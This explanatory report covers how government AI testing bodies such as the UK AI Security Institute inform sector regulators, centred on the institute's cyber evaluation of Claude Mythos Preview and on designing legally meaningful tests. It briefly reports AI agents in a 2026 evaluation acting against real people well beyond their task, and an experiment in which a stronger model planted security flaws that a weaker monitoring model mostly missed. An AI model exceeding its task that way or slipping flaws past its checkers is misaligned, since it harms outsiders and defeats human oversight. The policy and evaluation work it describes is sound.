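# Government AI testing as an input to sector regulation

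## What testing bodies and regulators do

In government AI testing, public institutes and laboratories measure what AI systems can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. A *testing body* is any such institute or laboratory that designs or runs tests and reports what they show, whether or not it has legal powers. In sector regulation, which is much older, an authority with legal powers, the *sector regulator*, supervises one field of activity, such as banking, medicines or online services. Most testing bodies cannot order anyone to do anything, and few sector regulators can test an advanced AI model themselves. So a finding about a model usually has to pass from a testing body to a sector regulator before it changes what any firm must do.

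### From a hacking test to a stress test for banks

An example from British finance began on 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model so good at finding software flaws that the company held it back from general release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government's science department, tested the model's hacking ability in two ways and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first test used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second, harder test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps from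 first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

In AISI's test, Mythos Preview started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems, and would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A large bank should be well defended, so the test did not show whether the model could attack one, which is what a bank supervisor would most want to know.

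Finance officials reacted quickly. According to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made AISI's finding public while chiefs of the Bank of England and the Treasury were preparing to meet about the threat. The Bank supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA); the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement. In the text that the FCA published, they told firms to find, rank and fix more software weaknesses, and faster, to watch for weaknesses in suppliers' software, and to be able to contain an attack and recover from it quickly. They gave no test scores and added a note that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations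 for frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, nonetheless treated the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA wants firms to apply the existing rules.

The link between testing and supervision is mostly a matter of timing until July, when it becomes explicit. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) answered questions from the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee and cited AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind. Bailey repeated the caution that success in a simulation does not prove that a model can reliably attack well-defended targets, but still concluded that frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, "raises the bar for what constitutes a 'severe but plausible' scenario".

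The phrase "severe but plausible" comes from the UK's operational resilience rules. A bank must decide how much disruption is tolerable for each important service, such as payments, and must be able to stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. If supervisors come to regard a more severe attack as plausible, the bank must do more to comply, even though the wording of the rule hasn't changed.

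The pressure has grown since. In the July issue of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England urged firms to act on the May statement, and UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, pointed to AISI's testing when it summarised that issue for its members. In the November issue, the Bank described AI agents and freely downloadable models as making cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability. It will now include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 resilience stress test (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). The test has limited force because it is exploratory and the large firms that the Bank invites take part voluntarily (Bank of England, *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*). In mid-November the regulators also proposed guidance on preparing for and recovering from cyberattacks (Investment Week, *UK regulators set cyberattack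 expectations as incidents rise*, 2026). The consultation runs until 26 February 2027, and the guidance would explain existing requirements without adding any.

Nearly eight months after the test, banks face sharper expectations under existing rules. It is hard to say how much of this AISI caused, because Bailey also credited talks with firms and AI developers, and threat intelligence from the National Cyber Security Centre. Banks also needed little persuading. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, cited by Business Quarter, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking skills to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

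### Evaluation, benchmark, standard, guidance and rule

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. AISI's ten runs of Mythos Preview through "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation, were an evaluation. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing systems. The simulation serves as a benchmark when many models attempt it under the same limits. AISI also used it this way, allowing recent models up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the usual measure of how much work it does). Some older models were allowed only 10 million, so their scores can be compared with those of recent models only up to that limit.

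The remaining uses are hypothetical for this test. A *technical standard* is a published specification, usually voluntary until a law, contract or regulator refers to it. A standard for "The Last Ones" would fix the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools available and what counts as a completed step, so that different laboratories would get the same result for the same model.

*Supervisory guidance* is a regulator's written expectations of the firms it oversees. It is not formally law, but it is backed by the regulator's powers. The PRA could tell banks to assume that an attacker has software that can finish "The Last Ones" unaided, and its supervisors would then ask each bank's board what it had done in response. A bank that ignored the guidance would not break the law by doing so, but it would have trouble showing that it had met the rule the guidance interprets.

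A *binding rule* creates a duty that an authority or a court can enforce. Suppose a statute barred developers from releasing, without extra safeguards, any model that completes the simulation "The Last Ones" in at least five of ten attempts. Five would be the *threshold*, the score at which a legal consequence follows. The score would then matter far more, and AISI's own results show why relying on it would be difficult. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. The later version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete. Under the hypothetical statute, the developer could release the earlier version without extra safeguards but not the later one, even though both are called Mythos Preview.

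Ten attempts is also a small sample. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a warning to banks, which depends only on whether a model can do the task at all, but a developer facing a ban would challenge the figure in court.

### The testing bodies

Seven public bodies come up repeatedly in this field, most of them created in the year after the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

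| Body | Set up | Home and legal basis | Stated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; ministerial decision | Tests of advanced models, safety research, advice to government |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); administrative decision | National-security evaluations, assessments of foreign systems, help with voluntary standards |
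| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission; Commission decision, then the EU's AI Act | Supervision of general-purpose models, evaluation methods, codes of practice |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency; government decision | Evaluation methods and guides, work on standards |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University; government designation | Research on testing, safe model design and content assurance |
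| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Federal innovation department; government decision | Research on the risks of advanced AI, partly through outside scientists |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute; AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Evaluation, safety research, international cooperation |

The British institute began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies and researchers. Ministers said that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not label any system safe or take responsibility for a developer's decision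 to release one. It was to act as an early warning system, and the Mythos episode fits that description rather well.

The American centre has had three names. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, a measurement agency with no regulatory role over AI, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The preferred federal term is now "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and the centre became CAISSI. The new term does not indicate how powerful a system is. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now headed *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017) and still covers testing, guidelines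 and standards. Assessments from before the change keep the name CAISI. Canada's institute uses the same abbreviation, so anyone reading documents from 2025 or 2026 has to check which country is meant.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, above all in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It looks for back doors and hidden foreign influence in rival countries' systems. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, while the British institute's three founding functions include no similar duty. A European or Asian regulator that uses a CAISSI test is therefore relying on a body with a declared interest in how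 strict that regulator is. This is a reason to want the method published along with the score, though it does not make the test wrong.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Elsewhere, the bodies that test AI are mostly separate from those that enforce the rules, and people disagree about whether they should be.

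### Why a regulator would use someone else's test

AI testing specialists are scarce. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, with experience in industry, universities and non-profit laboratories, and funding of £66 million a year. A medicines agency or data protection authority that wanted a similar team would have to compete for the same specialists with AI companies that pay far more, and then find enough work to keep the team busy.

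A regulator may also be unable to test the system it is worried about, because developers restrict the models with the strongest hacking skills to partners they trust. AISI can test leading models before release, under arrangements that developers enter voluntarily. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments could evaluate national-security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. It also argued that outsiders had no way to verify the results of developers' own tests.

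One general model may draft letters in a bank, summarise patients' notes in a hospital and handle complaints for a phone company. If each industry's regulator tested it separately, they would repeat most of the work and might publish conflicting results. The industries also depend on one another. A bank cannot make payments without electricity and telecoms, as Bailey pointed out, so a finding about hacking concerns the energy regulator as much as the Bank of England.

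When several regulators rely on one test, a flaw in it misleads all of them in the same direction. They also depend on the testing body's choice of what to test. The British institute's 2023 priorities included biased outputs and discrimination, which matter a good deal to regulators of lending and hiring. The examples of research areas that AISI now lists range from cyber misuse to the manipulation of people by AI, but do not include bias. Regulators concerned about bias will have to find other tests or run their own.

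### Testing a model and testing a product

A *general model* is a trained system that its developer offers to many customers for many purposes. A *product* is what a firm builds with it. A bank building a mortgage assistant, for instance, would take a general model and add its own instructions, lending criteria, a connection to customer records, filters on what the assistant may say, and perhaps an employee who checks the answers. EU law makes the same distinction, with separate duties for "general-purpose AI models" and "AI systems".

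The two need different tests. AISI can find out whether the model can break into a network, but that doesn't show whether the mortgage assistant misstates monthly repayments or serves applicants worse when their English is poor. Those faults depend on what the bank added and who its customers are, and the financial regulator is better placed to look for them. The FCA already does some of this. In its AI Live Testing scheme, firms try out AI systems in real conditions with the regulator's support, and its Supercharged Sandbox lets firms experiment at an earlier stage. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from both schemes and from ordinary supervision.

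Test results for a model apply only partly to products built on it. If a model can write working attack code, a product built on it may be able to do so too unless the firm's restrictions hold, so someone has to test those restrictions. A good result for the product is no evidence about what others could do with the model. The Mythos case shows why a financial supervisor cannot rely on product tests alone. The danger was that criminals might use the model to attack a bank, and the bank could not have assessed that danger by testing its own AI products.

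Even a test of a model alone involves some of the choices that go into a product, since the testers have to give the model tools, instructions and a budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected it to do better with more. The score therefore measures the model in that set-up, and an attacker with more money or better tools could get further with the same model.

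## Deciding who tests and who makes the rules

Before a test can change what a firm does, somebody has to develop it, run it and collect the evidence, judge what the evidence shows, and act on that judgement by ordering a change, attaching a condition or refusing permission. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses the first three steps to compare how other industries check risky products, but it leaves out the last, which matters just as much for regulation. Most proposals for AI divide this work in one of four ways.

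| Design | Who develops and runs the test | Who judges the evidence | Who acts on it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory institute | The institute | The institute, in a report | A separate regulator, if it chooses | UK AISI |
| Regulator with its own laboratory | The sector regulator | The sector regulator | The sector regulator, in its own field | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for medical devices |
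| Supervised private assessors | Private firms, to requirements that the state sets or approves | The same firms, while the state checks their work | A regulator | US authorisation of radio devices |
| Central AI regulator | The regulator, or developers under its supervision | The regulator | The regulator, for all developers of general models | EU AI Office |

### An institute that only advises

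The first AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan were technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The summary draws on *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The best argument for the design is that it encourages candour. AISI cannot fine a developer or delay a launch, so developers have less reason to limit what its testers see of an unreleased model. The institute also has no earlier approval to defend, so it can say freely that last year's model was more dangerous than anyone thought. A single team can also serve the whole government, which matters when specialists are scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens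 of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector.

But developers can stop cooperating, and regulators can ignore the findings. *Safety first?* (2024), an essay by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies technology and society, cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. This weakens the argument that developers will be candid with a tester that cannot punish them, because AISI had no such power and they still held back. In autumn 2026 AISI lost early access again, for 17 days, after the White House intervened.

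Defenders of the design can reply that Parliament could require developers to submit their models to AISI while leaving every decision about release to another body. AISI would then no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but it would still need a regulator willing to use its findings, as the Bank of England was in the Mythos case. Developers would probably also be less candid, since those under a legal duty may hand over only what the law requires.

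### A regulator with its own laboratory

A sector regulator can instead hire its own specialists and test the products it already oversees. The FDA comes close to this for medical devices. Stein and colleagues put its device-auditing staff at about 1,200, more than 70% of them technical specialists. The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is a much smaller step in the same direction.

Accountability is clearest under this arrangement because the people who chose the test work for the authority that made the decision, so a firm, a court or a parliamentary committee knows whom to question. The regulator can also fit the test to its own rule and to the way people use the product. That fit matters because results for general models transfer poorly between settings, as Relins and Birks (2026) explain in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. A narrow system, such as one that matches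 faces, has a fixed task and a known error rate, so a result from one police force is informative for the next. A general model produces open-ended text with no agreed standard of correctness. A health regulator that wants to know whether such a model summarises patients' notes safely would learn little from tests of how it summarises witness statements.

Duplicate laboratories are expensive when specialists are so scarce, and some fields may be unable to produce the evidence at all. Relins and Birks, who study policing, want a national safety body, rather than existing police procedures, to have the independence and authority to decide when police can use general models responsibly. They also call for a pause on operational use until the evidence exists.

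A regulator can avoid much of the duplication by using a national institute's model tests and spending its own money on testing products. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended a version of this. It also warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, compared with AISI's £66 million, and suggested fees or levies on industry like those in medicines and finance. But sector regulators usually charge the firms they oversee, so banks and hospitals might end up paying to check models they did not build.

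### Private assessors under state supervision

The state can also set or approve the requirements and accredit competent firms to test against them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose this for Britain, starting with AI in critical national infrastructure. AISI would help define what an assessor must be able to do, and the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which already accredits laboratories and inspectors in other fields, would accredit the firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that ministers would first have to widen AISI's mandate, because it is a security research body.

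Private testing is attractive because firms can hire quickly when many new products arrive and cut back afterwards, which is hard for a government department. Firms can also compete on their testing methods. The government can keep its own staff small. Stein and colleagues count fewer than 30 public audit staff in the American regimes for radio devices and for company accounts.

When a developer chooses and pays its assessor, an assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and it may also keep quiet about what it learns. Stein and colleagues cite the Enron scandal, in which financial auditors withheld information. American policy now carries the same risk. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If each developer is free to pick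 its own auditor, this is the least independent form of outside testing.

A government can reduce the conflict of interest by appointing the assessor itself, paying it from a levy and rechecking a sample of its work. Stein and colleagues point out that many publicly appointed auditors also sell consultancy, so appointment doesn't guarantee independence. Private firms also lack the sensitive knowledge that national-security tests require. A private assessor could check whether a hospital's AI assistant invents drug doses, but probably not whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

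### One regulator that tests and decides

The EU AI Office comes closest to being a central AI regulator that can both test and decide. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The Office can supervise the models after release, and the Commission can impose fines.

A body that both tests AI and makes the rules can act faster, because a bad result doesn't have to pass to another authority first. It also has more leverage. Drug companies run trials to the standards regulators set because a regulator can keep a drug off the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". That is too strong, since AISI's findings reached the Governor's assessment of cyber risk without any such powers. The claim is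 more convincing for dangers that no bank or hospital can manage itself, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons.

Critics worry about giving one office so much responsibility. If it misjudges a model, there may be no other public body with test results to compare, and officials who allowed a release have a reason to avoid finding out later that they were wrong. A more immediate problem is that the office has too much work. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site about the EU law, says the AI Office has few staff and that they are constantly working to urgent deadlines, so nobody is assigned to track the frontier of AI development. It recommends creating a foresight unit.

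More money would ease the overload. A legislature could also put testers and enforcers in separate teams, require the office to publish its methods, and give firms a right of appeal. But none of this would give the office detailed knowledge of mortgages or hospital wards, so sector regulators would still do most product testing even if there were a central regulator for models.

### How nine other industries divide the work

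Other industries faced the same choice long ago. Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes, eight of them American:

- safety certification of civil aircraft
- approval of medical software
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants
- cybersecurity of the power grid
- cybersecurity at defence contractors
- authorisation of radio devices
- audits of public companies' accounts
- risk monitoring of financial securities
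- audits of large online platforms, the one European case

For each, they rated seven conditions as low, medium or high. Four of these make up what they call *criticality*: how much harm could fall on outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how expensive it is to verify a firm's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information is. The other three are the size and concentration of the market, the rarity of the skills, and public attention. They then recorded who developed the tests, who collected the evidence, who judged it, and who checked the auditors.

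Public bodies did more of the work where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, the possible harm is catastrophic and the information is restricted. Public inspectors and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. Aviation is similar. For radio devices, the potential harm is lower, the information is less sensitive, and there are too many products for officials to test each one. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

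Public evaluators fit better where the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is secret, verification is costly and there are few firms. Private evaluators fit better where the risks are familiar, the procedure is standardised and the volume is high. Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture for advanced AI, with public bodies taking a direct part in tests for critical risks, especially where testers need to see inside the model or use sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could check a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks that need only the model's answers.

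This recommendation depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI is. Averaged over the seven conditions, on a scale from 1 to 3, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43, and radio devices and accounting 1.43 each. Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on the assumptions. The low end is closer to accounting than to aviation, and the high end is above nuclear cybersecurity. People who expect modest harm would therefore reach a different design from people who fear catastrophe, even if both used this comparison.

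The measurements are also rough. Stein and colleagues measured public attention by the number of Google News results, and assumed a market of six firms to estimate concentration in AI. More importantly, they recorded how industries arrange their audits, but not whether the audits work. An arrangement may be common because it is effective, or because a ministry already employed the right people when the industry was young.

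They also estimated staffing by scaling each industry's public audit staff to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, $25 billion. The estimate was 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear estimate is scaled up from only 40 staff, so a small error in that number would become a large one. Their conclusion that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff still seems reasonable, since they expect a single threat to occupy up to a dozen auditors. AISI's technical staff of just over 100 would be near the bottom of the range.

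### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what governments have adopted or drafted for general-purpose AI. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, Korea, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. It excludes the United States and China because they host frontier developers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills, using the same search terms and an eight-step relevance test. They worked from original documents, used AI tools to help extract much of the text, and recorded a confirmed absence when a complete search found nothing. Experts then checked the results, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest.

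The paper lists 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and the other 130 are guidance, strategy or bills that no legislature has passed. Four of the six binding provisions impose a test or check on anyone, and two of those four apply to the organisation that built the model. These two are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's AI law. The paper is inconsistent on Korea, because according to its abstract no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a model developer.

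Self-assessment appears in 90 of the provisions, and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some offer both. Most provisions name a kind of test but don't define a pass. Independent checks tend to come from financial supervisors and data protection authorities, which already had the powers, and seldom from AI-specific instruments.

Schwab and colleagues sort the jurisdictions that have acted into four groups, which only partly match the four designs:

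- The EU places binding duties on developers.
- Britain, Japan and Canada have the state do the testing, with developers taking part by agreement.
- Singapore and India publish methods that nobody has to use.
- Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on authorities that already had a hold over firms for other reasons, such as government buyers and the Emirates' central bank.

Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The other ten are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Switzerland. Canada's body, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. Governments have built testing capacity much faster than they have created duties, and Schwab and colleagues consider the lack of authority a bigger problem than any lack of capability.

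The count comes from legal texts, and practice may differ. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so firms may still comply with a body that has no formal power. An office with strong legal powers may lack the staff to use them, which the mapping does not measure. The categories come partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU looks the most complete. The researchers chose the sample deliberately and warn against generalising from it. They left out defence and national security, although much of AISI's testing concerns national security. The omission of the United States and China matters most. Their governments have the most direct power over the leading developers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute counted China in 2024 among the few with binding rules on advanced AI.

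### The argument in Britain

The British government has defended the advisory design since 2023, despite pressure from two sides to change it. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that AISI's tests could not show that AI products were safe. Developers can train a model on the test questions, and small changes after the test can alter its behaviour. Above all, safety depends on where and how people use the product. The institute wanted AISI to work with properly funded sector regulators to test products in particular settings. It also wanted new laws to let AISI and the regulators demand access to models, training data and documents, and block releases that appear too unsafe.

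In July 2024 the institute followed this with a longer report. UKAuthority highlighted its call for certification schemes for third-party evaluators and for powers for regulators to examine models and possibly block them. In ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, said that policymakers "should be wary about basing policy decisions on [the tests] alone".

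There is some tension in this position, because tests too weak to show that a product is safe may also be too weak to justify a ban. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that giving regulators these powers would lead to better tests. Under the voluntary system, companies concentrate on performance and on problems that would embarrass them, but a regulator that can refuse approval could demand evidence about harm to the public. Drug regulation supports this argument up to a point, but a drug has a known use and dose, as the institute itself observed, and a general model has neither.

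By 2024 ministers had accepted that Britain would eventually need legislation, but they have not hurried to introduce it. In August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 22 September the Prime Minister promised work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published on 12 October, describes the institute's part in that work. It states that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" but will help industry and other governments work out good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

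Starting with good practice makes sense while the methods are changing so fast, and it protects AISI's relations with developers. But AISI also describes risks as emerging earlier, during development. Sector regulators mostly deal with a model only after a firm has built a product on it, and Britain has no regulator for AI development. If a developer ignored the agreed practice inside its own laboratory, it is unclear which British authority would step in. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that giving AISI legal powers would take legislation, and would rather make the institute useful in other ways, above all as the anchor for a private testing industry. That would strengthen product testing but would not fill the gap in supervising developers.

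### Three bills in Congress

American politicians have moved towards a central regulator. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House of Representatives over the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require outside audits of advanced AI developers. In the same week of September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to let government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards and to make audits compulsory and independent. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

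By 4 December there were three serious proposals. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws on frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues describe how they differ:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
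- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing system, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models cause to third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

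None of these is law, and the FRONTIER Act has a weaker rival, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Whatever the draft's merits, developers are trying to shape the body that would judge their models, and a legislature has to take that into account when they give it technical advice.

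The bills would also test the argument from candour. CAISSI, which now relies on voluntary agreements with developers, is also part of the Commerce Department. If one of these bills passes, a developer that shares an early model with CAISSI will be sharing it with the department that can block its release. Resident evaluators, as in the SAFE AI draft, are one way to reduce this problem because they would depend less on what a company chose to share, but they would need safeguards against growing too close to the people they work beside.

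### Questions to answer before choosing

The choice depends first on how the government wants to use test results. A government that only wants warnings, like the one to banks about Mythos, can manage with an advisory institute. An order that stops a product needs firmer evidence and a way for the developer to appeal.

If a government wants testing to lead to more than warnings, it has to decide which authority must respond to a bad result, and how soon. Ten of the eleven evaluation bodies in the mapping of twenty jurisdictions cannot act themselves, so the law should name an authority that can for each kind of risk. This is hardest for risks that belong to no existing sector.

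It is unclear whether the government can make a foreign developer cooperate. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access a condition of operating in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. That may work on a company that wants British customers, but it is less certain to work when the company's own government has asked it to withhold the model.

Whether the government should use public testers or private assessors depends on how many tests it needs each year and how secret they are. Public testers suit work on a few unreleased models and classified threats. If there are thousands of ordinary products to test, private assessors are a better fit, but the government then also has to decide who selects and pays them. It should ask early whether it can recruit enough specialists, because an office without testers cannot fulfil a statutory duty to test.

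Finally, a government that gives a testing body more power should decide beforehand who else can order it to stop. During an AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI counted nineteen such events across ten runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. AISI published an account, paused its riskiest cyber tests and set its own conditions for restarting. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and resumed most evaluation work around the end of September, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

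## Turning a legal duty into a test

Any body that runs tests needs something definite to measure, which legislation seldom provides. A law may require a product to be "safe" or a firm to protect its customers. A tester has to turn those words into specific questions for a particular system and a rule for marking the answers, and each choice can make the test a less accurate measure of what the law requires. *Validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property that the legal duty concerns. A test can give the same score every time and still have low validity if it consistently measures something else.

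### A hypothetical gas supplier

Suppose a gas supplier runs a chat assistant built on a general model. Customers ask it about bills, boilers and sometimes a smell of gas. The supplier has a legal duty to protect customers from harm, and the energy regulator decides that the assistant's rate of dangerous advice must be under 1% of cases. The supplier, the rule and all the figures about them are hypothetical. Turning this duty into a usable test takes nine decisions, in this order.

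| Step | The gas supplier's case | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the duty | Customers must not come to physical harm by following the assistant's advice | Legislature or regulator |
| 2. Name the harm | Fire, explosion and carbon monoxide poisoning, but not a wrong bill | Regulator, advised by gas engineers |
| 3. Choose the measurable property | The share of conversations about a hazard in which the advice is dangerous | Testing body proposes, regulator approves |
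| 4. Define the system and its users | The assistant as customers get it, with its instructions and filters, used by people who may be frightened or write poor English | Regulator, using facts from the supplier |
| 5. Sample the cases | 300 hazard conversations, picked at random from the supplier's records | Testing body |
| 6. Choose the scoring method | An AI grader marks every answer, and engineers check its marking | Testing body, with the engineers |
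| 7. Set the threshold | Under 1% | Regulator or legislature |
| 8. Report the uncertainty | A 95% upper bound on the true rate | Testing body, at a confidence level that the regulator chooses |
| 9. Say what a fail means | Staff take over hazard questions until the assistant passes | Regulator |

The regulator should settle all nine before anyone sees a score. Otherwise a supplier that fails will argue that the hardest cases were unrealistic, and a regulator that wanted a fail will find reasons to tighten the marking. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI similarly aims to define in advance which results in its own work would count as crossing a threshold.

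The third step can decide the outcome because "under 1% of cases" could mean 1% of all conversations or 1% of those about a hazard. If one conversation in 50 concerns a hazard, and the assistant gives dangerous advice in a fifth of those, the rate over all conversations is 0.4%. The assistant would pass under the first definition despite endangering one in five of the customers who most needed help.

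The regulator also has to say whether an omission counts as a failure. If only bad advice counted, an assistant that refused every question would score perfectly. If a customer reports a smell of gas and the assistant only offers an engineer's visit next Tuesday, it has said nothing false, but the customer is still in danger.

AISI suggests sampling prompts from recorded conversations with the kind of user the test is about, which preserves the misspellings and omissions that a tester would correct. AISI also found that models' performance varied greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one was not enough to judge the rest. The same could easily be true of gas. If all 300 cases are about leaks, a pass is little evidence that a model can handle reports of carbon monoxide, which has no smell and which customers describe as a headache.

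### Marking the answers

Testers can't let customers follow dangerous advice to find out whether it injures them, so the test uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the harm. Here the proxy is a judgement about the text of the answer. Someone has to check that the proxy is a good one, for instance by asking engineers whether the answers marked "dangerous" are the ones that would lead to an accident.

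Engineers could mark 300 answers themselves, but probably not 30,000. AISI uses language models to grade answers to many of its open-ended questions, following marking guides written by experts, and calibrates these graders against human experts' scores. This calibration is very important when the threshold is low. If the grader misses one dangerous answer in five, an assistant whose true rate of dangerous answers is 1.25% will appear to have a rate of 1%.

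Missing one in five would not be unusually bad. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, in which a weaker model checked code written by a stronger one. The weaker model missed about half of the security flaws the stronger model had deliberately planted. Graders are much better now, but the models they grade have also improved a lot.

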